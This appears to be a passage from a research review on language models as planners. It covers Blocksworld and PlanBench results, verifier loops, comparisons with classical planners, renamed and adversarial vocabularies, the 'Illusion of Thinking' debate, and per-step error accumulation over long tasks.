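| Logistics (delivering packages) | 200 | 94 | – |
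| Logistics, random strings as names | 200 | 52 | – |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | 23.6 | 0.9 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to set places) | 55 | 12.7 | 10.9 |

On the small Blocksworld problems, o1-preview scored 97.8%. Its score fell to 52.8% when the problems were renamed with the Mystery vocabulary, which was still more than ten times what any chat model had managed. The Mystery vocabulary had been public for two years and might have been in the training data, so another version used random strings as names. On that version the score fell further, to 37.3%, but the prompt format changed at the same time, so the names may not account for all of the further drop.

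o1-preview had more trouble with longer problems. The 110 larger Blocksworld problems used ordinary names but needed at least 20 actions, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. A cap on reasoning tokens may explain some of this. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that the number of tokens levelled off as problems got harder, and suspected that OpenAI was limiting them in the preview.

o1-preview was also expensive. At the time, 100 problems cost about $42, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. Fast Downward solved every small Blocksworld problem, ran hundreds of times faster, and cost practically nothing.

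The researchers then gave o1-preview 100 unsolvable problems, which they made by adding one more requirement to the goal of a solvable problem. In one example, the goal requires D to be on C and C to be on D. These are among the easiest unsolvable problems to recognize. The hand can turn any arrangement of blocks into any other, so a Blocksworld goal is impossible only when it contradicts itself, and a solver can see that without considering any actions.

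o1-preview correctly called 27% of them unsolvable. In another 19% it returned an empty plan without explanation, and in the remaining 54% it wrote out a full plan that could not work. Now and then it defended such a plan. It once argued that a goal counted as achieved because it had been true for a while partway through, and on another occasion that A was "on" C because A was on B and B was on C. With random strings as names it recognised only 16%, and it also wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Chat models had almost never called any problem impossible, so they avoided that second mistake only by never giving the answer.

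### Adding a verifier

As a remedy, Valmeekam and colleagues put the model in a loop with a verifier. The model proposes a plan and the verifier checks it. If the plan fails, the model receives the verifier's feedback and tries again. The loop is sound because it returns only plans that have passed. The researchers stopped it after ten rounds, or earlier if the results had levelled off.

| Test | o1-preview alone (%) | With the verifier (%) | Rounds | Cost alone | Cost with the verifier |
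|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 23.6 | 98.2 | 7 | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban | 12.7 | 43.6 | 7 | $43 | $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64 | 94 | 10 | $27 | $56 |
| Travel planning | 10 | 65 | 10 | $68 | $432 |

Part of the gain comes from having more tries. If o1-preview had attempted each of the larger Blocksworld problems seven times, with a 23.6% chance each time, it would have solved about 85% of them (1 − 0.764⁷), and fewer if some problems were harder than others. The loop solved 98.2%, so the feedback probably helped too. On Sokoban, the same calculation gives 61%, more than the loop's 43.6%, so repetition alone could explain that gain.

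Repeated checking can also help a cheaper model beat a more expensive one. On a set of calendar-scheduling problems, o1-mini by itself solved 94% for $2.70, while GPT-4o-mini, a small chat model, solved 97% for $2.48 with up to 50 rounds of checking.

It matters that the verifier is a separate program. Kambhampati and colleagues had earlier asked GPT-4 to check its own work on graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours. It did worse than when it gave its first answer, because it rejected correct colourings and went on to incorrect ones. The drawback of an outside verifier is that somebody has to write down the rules of the problem exactly. PlanBench comes with such rules, but somebody would have to write them for a task like planning a wedding.

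If exact rules are needed anyway, a model can write them and leave the planning to a conventional program. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) had models translate English descriptions into PDDL, which they passed to a classical planner. With GPT-4o, this produced correct plans for 60 of 100 Blocksworld problems, compared with 33 when the model planned by itself. On Mystery Blocksworld, the figures were 70 and zero. That contrast somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the English descriptions of the Mystery problems were almost word-for-word translations of PDDL. Performance fell when the descriptions sounded more natural. The reasoning model o3-mini gained no such advantage from the method because it already planned well on its own.

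### 360 new problems

By early 2025, reasoning models could solve a fair share of standard planning competition problems. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 of these problems. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on, each solved 63.4%, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all but two. But the problems came from competitions held between 2000 and 2014, and they or their solutions may well have been in the models' training data. Even with thinking mode off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.1%.

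Corrêa and colleagues avoided this by generating new problems. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and made 45 problems in each, following the competition's settings for size. These problems are far bigger than PlanBench's. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the commonly used PlanBench set.

Each model got the domain and task files in PDDL, worked examples from two other domains, and a short list of mistakes to avoid. It had one attempt per problem and no tools, so it could not run code or call a planner. The researchers counted a problem as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. For comparison, they ran three classical planners: LAMA, which is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, the winners of two tracks of the 2023 competition.

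Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360, against 234 for Scorpion Maidu, the best of the planners. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA, and R1 solved 157. Among the chat models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 none. The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain | Task | Best classical planner | R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange blocks | 29 | 19 | 21 | 34 |
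| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, minding allergies | 31 | 33 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic | Carry passengers in an elevator | 45 | 27 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on another planet | 34 | 9 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to set places | 22 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 38 | 38 | 45 | 45 |
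| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 16 | 27 | 30 |

The column for classical planners shows the best result among the three in each domain, for a total of 253. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat each planner individually but fell short of this combined total. Its lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on which domains are included. Without Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions many times, Scorpion Maidu would be ahead by 181 to 156.

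A margin of 11 problems is also not very secure when each model had a single attempt. Gemini 3 Pro, the previous version, solved 35 Blocksworld problems with ordinary names and 39 with random strings. The random strings are unlikely to have helped, so a difference of a few problems within a domain is probably chance. The totals support no claim stronger than "about as good as the best general-purpose planners on this set", which was not true of any language model two years earlier.

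The models are clearly behind in Rovers, Sokoban and Miconic. The Miconic result is surprising because the domain is easy enough that all three planners solved every problem. All three domains have long plans. The longest that LAMA found were 860 steps in Sokoban, 1,194 in Rovers and 1,438 in Miconic, compared with 21 in Spanner and 62 in Floortile. A single wrong action makes a plan invalid, so a model that has the right method may still make a mistake somewhere in a thousand steps.

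Blocksworld is an exception to this pattern, since Gemini does well there even though the plans are also long. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces show that it often uses the standard method of first moving every block to the table, which takes many steps but few decisions.

Models can sometimes produce very long valid plans. GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 steps for a Miconic problem. LAMA solved every Miconic problem in at most 1,438 steps, so GPT-5's plan was at least 291 steps longer than necessary. The study counts any valid plan as a success, regardless of length.

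The study also leaves computing resources out of the scores. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. These results give a company with a well-defined logistics problem no reason to replace its planner with a language model. The argument for using language models is that they can also take on problems nobody has formalised, which the study didn't test.

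### Newer models on renamed problems

Corrêa and colleagues ran all 360 problems again with random strings for names. The classical planners' results stay the same by construction.

| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
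| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

Every model does worse when random strings replace ordinary names, but the losses are now only partial. Gemini 3.1 Pro still comes within three problems of Scorpion Maidu, though it writes many more reasoning tokens than it does with ordinary names and sometimes hits its limit of 65,536.

Gemini's score on the renamed problems does not seem to depend on recognising the domains. Its traces show that it regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, even though every name had been removed. Training data contain plenty of material on these domains, so the model might have been recalling solutions. But it never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, and renaming reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't. If recognition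 were raising the score, the number should have fallen further in the unrecognised domains.

"Never identified" is based on summaries of Gemini's traces. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that Gemini's public interface shows only these summaries, which leave out much of the text. Gemini may therefore have recognised a domain in a passage that the summary dropped. Even so, recognition would not be much of an objection. Once all the names are random, a model can recognise Sokoban only from which actions are possible when and what they change, which is the structure a planner is supposed to work from.

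Random strings are not the worst case, though. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small model to invent names that mislead. They used GRPO, the method behind R1, and rewarded the small model whenever a DeepSeek reasoning model failed to plan with the names it had made up. A conventional solver confirmed that every renamed problem was still solvable. They then tried the names on an updated R1 from May 2025 and on o4-mini:

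| Task and model | Ordinary names (%) | Random English words (%) | Misleading names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, R1 | 89 | 56 | 33 |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 40 |
| Unlocking a door, R1 | 83 | 73 | 14 |
| Unlocking a door, o4-mini | 93 | 57 | 16 |

In the door task, the solver walks across a grid, picks up a key and opens a door with it. This is too simple for the length of the plan or the number of possibilities to explain the fall from 83% to 14%.

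Obadinma and Zhu then asked R1 to guess what each misleading name stood for, and rewrote the problems using its guesses. R1 guessed most of the names correctly, even in vocabularies where it had failed to plan, and could then solve most of the problems. These results come mainly from a simple navigation task, and those for Blocksworld were similar but somewhat weaker. R1 could work out the names and it could plan, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. GPT-4 had failed even when told what the names meant. The old objection that renaming tests a model's reading as well as its planning therefore applies to R1, though it didn't explain GPT-4's failure.

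*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, typically needs 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a renamed Blocksworld problem, far more than for an ordinary one. When GPT-4.1 was prompted to reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 92% on ordinary problems to 18% on renamed ones.

This makes one otherwise careful experiment hard to use. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names in 40 small Blocksworld problems, a quarter at a time. Success fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 40% with all of them replaced. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older chat model, and limited its output to 2,048 tokens, about a tenth of what QwQ-32B uses. The experiment shows that names affect a chat model with a tight output limit, but not how much they affect a reasoning model.

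### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible. Bohnet and colleagues seem to contradict this, reporting that Gemini 3 Pro tracks the shortest possible length with "near-perfect precision" on problems that classical planners fail to solve.

They used special families of Blocksworld problems for which a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. In most of them, the goal is to build one tower out of blocks that start in separate towers, with other blocks on top of them. If *d*(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of block *b*, and the goal tower has *k* blocks, the shortest plan has

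2 · Σ *d*(*b*) + 2(*k* − 1)

actions. Each block in the way takes two actions to move to the table, and each block of the new tower except the lowest takes two to put in place. In their simplest mixed problem, seven blocks cover one goal block and three cover the other, which gives 2 · (7 + 3) + 2 · 1 = 22.

The detailed results are more modest than the summary:

| Family | Problems | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
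|---|---|---|---|
| One goal block under a very tall tower | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Many towers with one goal block each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Height, width and goals all growing | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Many towers with two goal blocks each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

Gemini failed on about two thirds of the problems in the first three families. Of the 43 valid plans it found there, 38 were as short as possible. On problems with two goal blocks in a tower, where order matters, the plans that weren't the shortest possible were typically 25 to 35% too long.

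The comparison with classical planners is also weak, because Bohnet and colleagues allowed the planners only 60 seconds per problem, while Corrêa and colleagues allowed half an hour. Bohnet and colleagues also did not try a specialised Blocksworld program like Slaney and Thiébaux's.

The formula works because these problems leave out the overlapping deadlocks that make shortest plans hard to find. When each tower contains only one goal block, no block needs an extra move, so a solver finds a shortest plan if it clears the goal blocks and builds the tower without needless moves. Gemini's results therefore show that it can avoid wasted moves on a large scale, but they are not evidence that it can solve the NP-hard part of the problem.

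Bohnet and colleagues also tested the effect of renaming by rewriting the problems as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks, towers or tables. In that form, Gemini found 14 shortest plans for the tall towers and 14 for the family in which everything grows, almost the same as before. It also solved several large problems that it had failed to solve when they were described in terms of blocks.

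### What is left of the argument

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of the 360 renamed problems, so it is no longer true that language models fail once the original names are replaced. Chat models generally did fail, and GPT-4.1 still solved none of the 360 in 2025.

No tested model fully meets the standard that a planner should work from a problem's structure alone. Names that make no difference to Fast Downward can still make R1's plans invalid, and nobody has published results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on deliberately misleading names. This matters in deployment because real systems contain many badly named parts. The recommendation to use an outside verifier also still holds, because a model that solves two thirds of the problems doesn't indicate which of its plans are valid. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their study doesn't show whether newer models are better than o1-preview at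 recognising that no plan exists.

Success without the names does not prove that a model is planning, though, because it could recognise a familiar type of problem from its structure and apply a memorised recipe. Gemini appears to do this in Blocksworld, and it is a good way to get a valid plan. Applying a recipe is also very different from the retrieval that Kambhampati and colleagues had in mind, since no stored text contains the right thousand steps for a problem generated last year.

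Sokoban is a better test of whether models can do more than follow a recipe, because no simple method solves every puzzle. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so an early push can make a much later goal impossible. In 2024, o1-preview solved about one in eight small Sokoban puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 mostly larger puzzles, and 14 when every name was replaced with a random string. The best classical planner solved 22 of the 45.

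## Deciding steps and carrying them out

A model can fail a long task because it didn't find the right steps or because it made a mistake carrying them out. A verifier rejects the answer in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the model only makes mistakes in execution, it can give the steps to a program to run, or a small gain in accuracy can make it reliable. A model that can't find the steps has none to give a program. In June 2025, a group at Apple published results that some critics took as proof that reasoning models don't really reason, and several later experiments began as replies to that work.

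### Four puzzles that grow

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles that can get bigger without any change in the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where accuracy reached about zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^*N* − 1 | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
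| Checker Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, without moving backwards | (*N* + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take *N* actors and their *N* agents across in a small boat; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *N* blocks | Roughly proportional to *N* | About 30 blocks |

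The sizes in the last column are approximate because the models differed. This version of Blocks World has only three stacks, which rules out the usual method of first moving every block to the table.

The researchers mainly compared reasoning models with their chat counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They also tested o3-mini and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They collected 25 answers per model at each problem size, allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. Any valid solution counted, even if it was longer than necessary.

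On the smallest puzzles, the chat models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. On the largest, both scored zero, even when the chat models got enough extra tries to match the reasoning models' token use.

The researchers also checked the complete solutions that Claude wrote in its reasoning traces. On small puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then went on to try wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it tended to find the correct solution late, after several wrong ones, and it never found one on the largest puzzles.

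The traces got longer at first as the puzzles grew, but became shorter as accuracy approached zero, even though the models were mostly well below their token limits. The shortening was most noticeable in o3-mini and least noticeable in Claude.

In a last experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put pseudocode for a solution method in the prompt. Accuracy on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping still fell to zero at about the same puzzle sizes. They found this surprising because working out a method should take far more computation than following one.

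### The argument and the replies

From these results, Shojaee and colleagues conclude that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. On every puzzle, each model's accuracy falls to about zero beyond a certain size.
2. The large puzzles have the same rules as the small ones, so a model with a general method could solve them as well.
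3. The models had tokens to spare, so lack of space did not stop them.
4. Giving them a method does not help.
5. So the models have no general ability to solve such problems.

The fourth step is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. If a model fails even when it has the method, its failure without the method is not evidence that it couldn't find one. The paper describes the result as a weakness in "exact computation", which is closer to execution than to planning.

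Lawsen (2025) says Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and would have named the model as first author if the preprint server's rules had allowed it. Lawsen had the main idea, ran the experiments and noticed the most serious mistake in the River Crossing tests. The reply also contained mistakes, and Lawsen acknowledged two of them in a later version.

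Lawsen's first objection was that the models ran out of room to answer. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. The prompt also told models to write out complete move lists while thinking, and a model that wrote the list in both its trace and its answer would exceed the limit at 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

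But accuracy collapsed at 8 or 9 disks, where the list takes only about 2,600 to 5,100 tokens. Lawsen originally put the limit at 6 or 7 disks, assuming that a model rewrites the whole list at every step of its reasoning. Readers objected that models don't do this. In the revised reply, Lawsen drops the assumption, corrects a mistake in the number of tokens per move, and accepts that the collapse happens well before the limit.

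Lawsen now argues that models choose to stop early. In one output that a Twitter user posted, a model cuts its list short "to avoid making this too long". This might explain some of the short traces, but not the illegal moves. On the 8-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently with about 8 or more disks.

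This result supports part of the original finding, since output limits alone can't explain the collapse, but it doesn't show which kind of failure caused it. Even when the task is split into stages, the model must get all 255 moves right, with no chance to repair a mistake. Splitting may even make each decision harder, because the model has to work out the next move from a half-finished position instead of continuing a pattern it has just written.

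Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of the model take turns, and the results were worse. The pair had trouble with 4 or more disks. In most trials they made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. This is hard to describe as an error in carrying out a plan, because the moves don't seem to follow one.

In the original version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues included River Crossing puzzles that cannot be solved, because the boat had only three seats for six or more pairs. Lawsen pointed out that they had counted it as a failure when models did not solve these puzzles. The revised version leaves them out.

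Lawsen also writes that the models lost points for recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but gives no example of a model doing so. This would have been surprising, since o1-preview identified only 27% of a set of much more obviously impossible Blocksworld problems as impossible.

Most models were already failing at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings, so the impossible cases did not cause the collapse either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake on that puzzle around the fourth crossing.

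Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable puzzles. It had little trouble with a two-seat boat, which covers the three-pair case, or with a four-seat boat and as many as 100 pairs. The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings but is easy, because the same two steps repeat until everyone is over. Two pairs cross, then one pair rows back, so nobody is ever separated from their agent.

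That method needs four seats. With three seats, Gemini did worst on four and five pairs. These take far fewer crossings than 100 pairs, so the difficulty must lie mainly in deciding who crosses when. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain this difficulty by saying that five pairs lie between two easier ranges, but one of those ranges is more than five pairs with three seats, which they had just said was impossible.

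Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for precise figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is one of the models that failed to write out the moves for 8 disks.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models have probably seen this standard program in training, so producing it is weak evidence of reasoning. They are right that reciting a program doesn't show that a model could find a method for an unfamiliar puzzle. But the same fact undermines their own use of Tower of Hanoi, because if the models have already memorized the method, failing to write out the moves can't show that they were unable to find it.

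**Supplying the method.** This also explains why the pseudocode for Tower of Hanoi made no difference. It told the models something they already knew.

Shojaee and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the experiment on Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar. But the pseudocode they supplied for that puzzle is a general search procedure that tries each piece in each direction and backtracks when a move doesn't work out. A model that follows it still has to search for the correct moves, so this version doesn't separate finding the steps from carrying them out. A better test would supply a rule that gives the correct move in every position.

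### How small errors add up

It remains to ask how often a model would fail if it knew exactly what to do and only slipped now and then. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple formula for this. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of getting *t* steps right in a row is *p*^*t*. The horizon length *H* is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen level *s*. Setting *p*^*H* = *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives

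*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error makes the task fail.

When *s* is 0.5, or even odds, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a horizon length of ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has a horizon length of about 693. The second model can handle tasks ten times as long, although a test of single steps would barely show the difference.

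Tower of Hanoi needs 2^*N* − 1 moves, so the formula gives the following chances of a flawless solution:

| Disks | Moves | Chance at 99% per move | Chance at 99.9% per move | Accuracy needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 97.8% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 99.93% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 1.7% | 99.98% |

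In Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves. If a model's accuracy on each move stays the same, this roughly squares its chance of solving the puzzle. A model that succeeds 80% of the time at one size will succeed about 64% of the time with one more disk, then 41%, 17% and 3% with each further disk. On a graph, this looks like a sudden collapse. The collapse on Tower of Hanoi is real, but its shape alone is not evidence that the models lack a general method.

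Some of Apple's results don't fit the formula, though. If accuracy per move were constant, the first error should come at about the same point in any puzzle that is long enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Its accuracy per move seems to have been lower on the larger puzzle almost from the start.

A steady rate of slips fits the River Crossing results even worse. A model with 99% accuracy per step would complete an 11-step task about 90% of the time. Claude was nearly perfect on the 31 moves of the 5-disk Tower of Hanoi, so slips at that rate can't explain why it usually failed by the fourth of 11 crossings. It probably failed because it didn't know what to do. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few River Crossing puzzles of this size in training, which would also cause early failures.

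They also tried to rule out slips by running R1 at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token instead of choosing partly at random. R1 still collapsed, and it failed with 8 disks, which it had solved 18.2% of the time under the normal setting.

This test is weaker than it looks because Tower of Hanoi has just one starting position for each number of disks, and at temperature zero R1 should write nearly the same answer every time. A single mistake in that answer gives a score of zero for that number of disks. Something like this probably happened in Blocks World too, where R1 failed with four blocks at temperature zero but solved 44.1% of the same puzzles under the normal setting. More generally, a model can make the same slip repeatedly, such as losing its place at the same point in a list.

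### A task with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues then measured execution by itself. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the correct totals after those two words are 12 and 7. The model has nothing to plan, because the words it receives determine what to look up and in what order.

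The first tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, instructed to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But the chance that even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. By the formula, that corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. The model started out nearly perfect, so its accuracy must have fallen as it went on, and the measurements for individual turns confirm this.

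Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong, so the fall in accuracy needs another explanation.

Models may get worse as the text in front of them gets longer, or after seeing their own mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The length of the conversation stayed the same, so only the errors could affect its accuracy.

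Both explanations were partly right. Smaller models lost accuracy by turn 100 even when every earlier answer was correct. Very large chat models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect in that case, but they too got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to the way language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

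Turning on thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, which were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct history. Reinforcement learning may be the cause, because it rewards a model for being right instead of for continuing the text plausibly. But the researchers also deleted the reasoning traces from earlier turns, and the models' new traces did not refer to their old answers. Chat models also improved when the researchers removed the earlier conversation, so at least some of the benefit may come from ignoring earlier turns.

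The result covers only mistakes in earlier answers. When a model makes a mistake partway through Tower of Hanoi, that mistake is in the trace it is still writing, and the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning models are equally unaffected by such mistakes.

Finally, the researchers gave models many words at once and asked only for the total. They searched for the largest number of words at which a model was still right at least 80% of the time, a stricter standard than even odds. Without any written reasoning, even the biggest chat models could not handle more than six. R1 managed over 100. The last column below applies the formula to four of the other results:

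| Model | Steps at 80% success | Accuracy per step, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 can add up 18 times as many numbers as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their accuracy per step differs by less than 0.2 percentage points. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 would have an even chance of completing about 6,800 steps correctly. The per-step figures are rough because a model still gets full credit if it corrects a mistake before giving the total.

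GPT-5's result makes it less surprising that the model could write a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem. It also means that the collapse Apple observed at about 200 moves in models from early 2025 is not a general limit on reasoning models.

However, horizon lengths do not carry over well from one task to another. By the formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on sums would give it about a 62% chance of completing a 255-step task. Yet it consistently failed the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi, which has 255 moves, when working in stages. Addition is also unusually forgiving because the order doesn't matter, so a model can add the numbers in small groups and combine the results. In Tower of Hanoi, every move depends on the position after the previous one. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest tasks that can't be split up this way.

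### Counting squares in a corridor

Models had done poorly on ordinary Sokoban puzzles. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) simplified the game to straight corridors with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The player only has to push the box to the goal, so the answer for a horizontal corridor might be "right" repeated 30 times.

One study tested R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on corridors of 5 to 100 squares in four orientations, with eight attempts at each. All three did well on short corridors and almost always failed on long ones. Their performance began to fall steeply when the solution needed more than about 25 moves.

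Monti and colleagues think the models mainly miscount the squares, which appear in the prompt as a long row of identical symbols. This is more convincing than their claim that the results show a limit on planning ahead, because a corridor with one box requires no planning. Only an answer with exactly the right number of moves counted as correct, so a model that was one move short scored the same as one whose answer was entirely wrong.

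They then let GPT-5-mini use a classical planner. The model described the corridor in PDDL, and the planner worked out the moves. The model no longer had to decide the steps or carry them out, yet the results improved only modestly. When it failed, the PDDL was usually well formed but described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner correctly solved a different puzzle. Syntax errors occurred only seven times in the whole experiment.

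So a model can also fail on a long task because it misreads the problem before deciding on or carrying out any steps. Better planning or more careful execution would not fix that. Such misreading rarely happens in Tower of Hanoi, where the number of disks fully describes the puzzle, but it could matter a great deal in practical tasks where the model has to write the formal description itself.

Monti and colleagues found that the models wrote more on average as the corridors got longer, whether or not they got the answer right, whereas Apple had reported shorter traces. On long corridors, the models often hit the token limit, which was 32,768 for the OpenAI models, because they got stuck repeating the same move or piece of reasoning. A shrinking trace is therefore not a reliable sign that a problem is too hard for a model.

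### Nine puzzles and newer models

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues extended Apple's approach in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They used nine kinds of puzzle, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, each at five or six levels of difficulty. They tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also in Apple's study.

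GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro solved over 70%. Both remained reliable on River Crossing at difficulty levels where the other models often failed. The average success rate across all models and puzzles was high at the easiest level and fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels.

Utsho and colleagues interpret the steep fall as evidence against real reasoning. They expect a model that follows a proper method to get worse gradually as problems grow, and one that relies on superficial patterns to collapse abruptly. Yet for several of their puzzles they also give the chance of completing a solution of *L* steps as *p*^*L*, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right, and note that this leads to a sharp collapse on Tower of Hanoi. Under this formula, a model with a perfect method and a small, constant rate of slips would also collapse abruptly. How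 steep the fall looks also depends on how much harder the researchers made each level than the one before.

Their scoring has the familiar problem with output limits. They record a "collapse" whenever a model fails to give a complete answer in the required format within its token budget, and they did not raise the budget for harder levels. They would therefore count a model that had found the solution but ran out of tokens the same way as one that could not solve the problem at all.

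Two results suggest that this happened, or that something else went wrong with the format. Four of the six models failed even the easiest Sudoku, which they had to read and write as a string of 81 characters. GPT-5 Pro, the best model overall, failed the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, which DeepSeek V3.2 passed. DeepSeek V3.2 was also the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube, although it failed at early levels of other puzzles. These results are too uneven to identify one level of difficulty at which a model stops being able to reason.

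### Long chains of easy steps

Most of these puzzles have a textbook solution. *LongCoT*, a benchmark from 2026, instead uses 2,500 problems that experts wrote in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem has a short statement and an answer that a program can check, but reaching that answer takes many interdependent steps and tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. The designers chose steps that leading models can manage individually. At the benchmark's release, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%.

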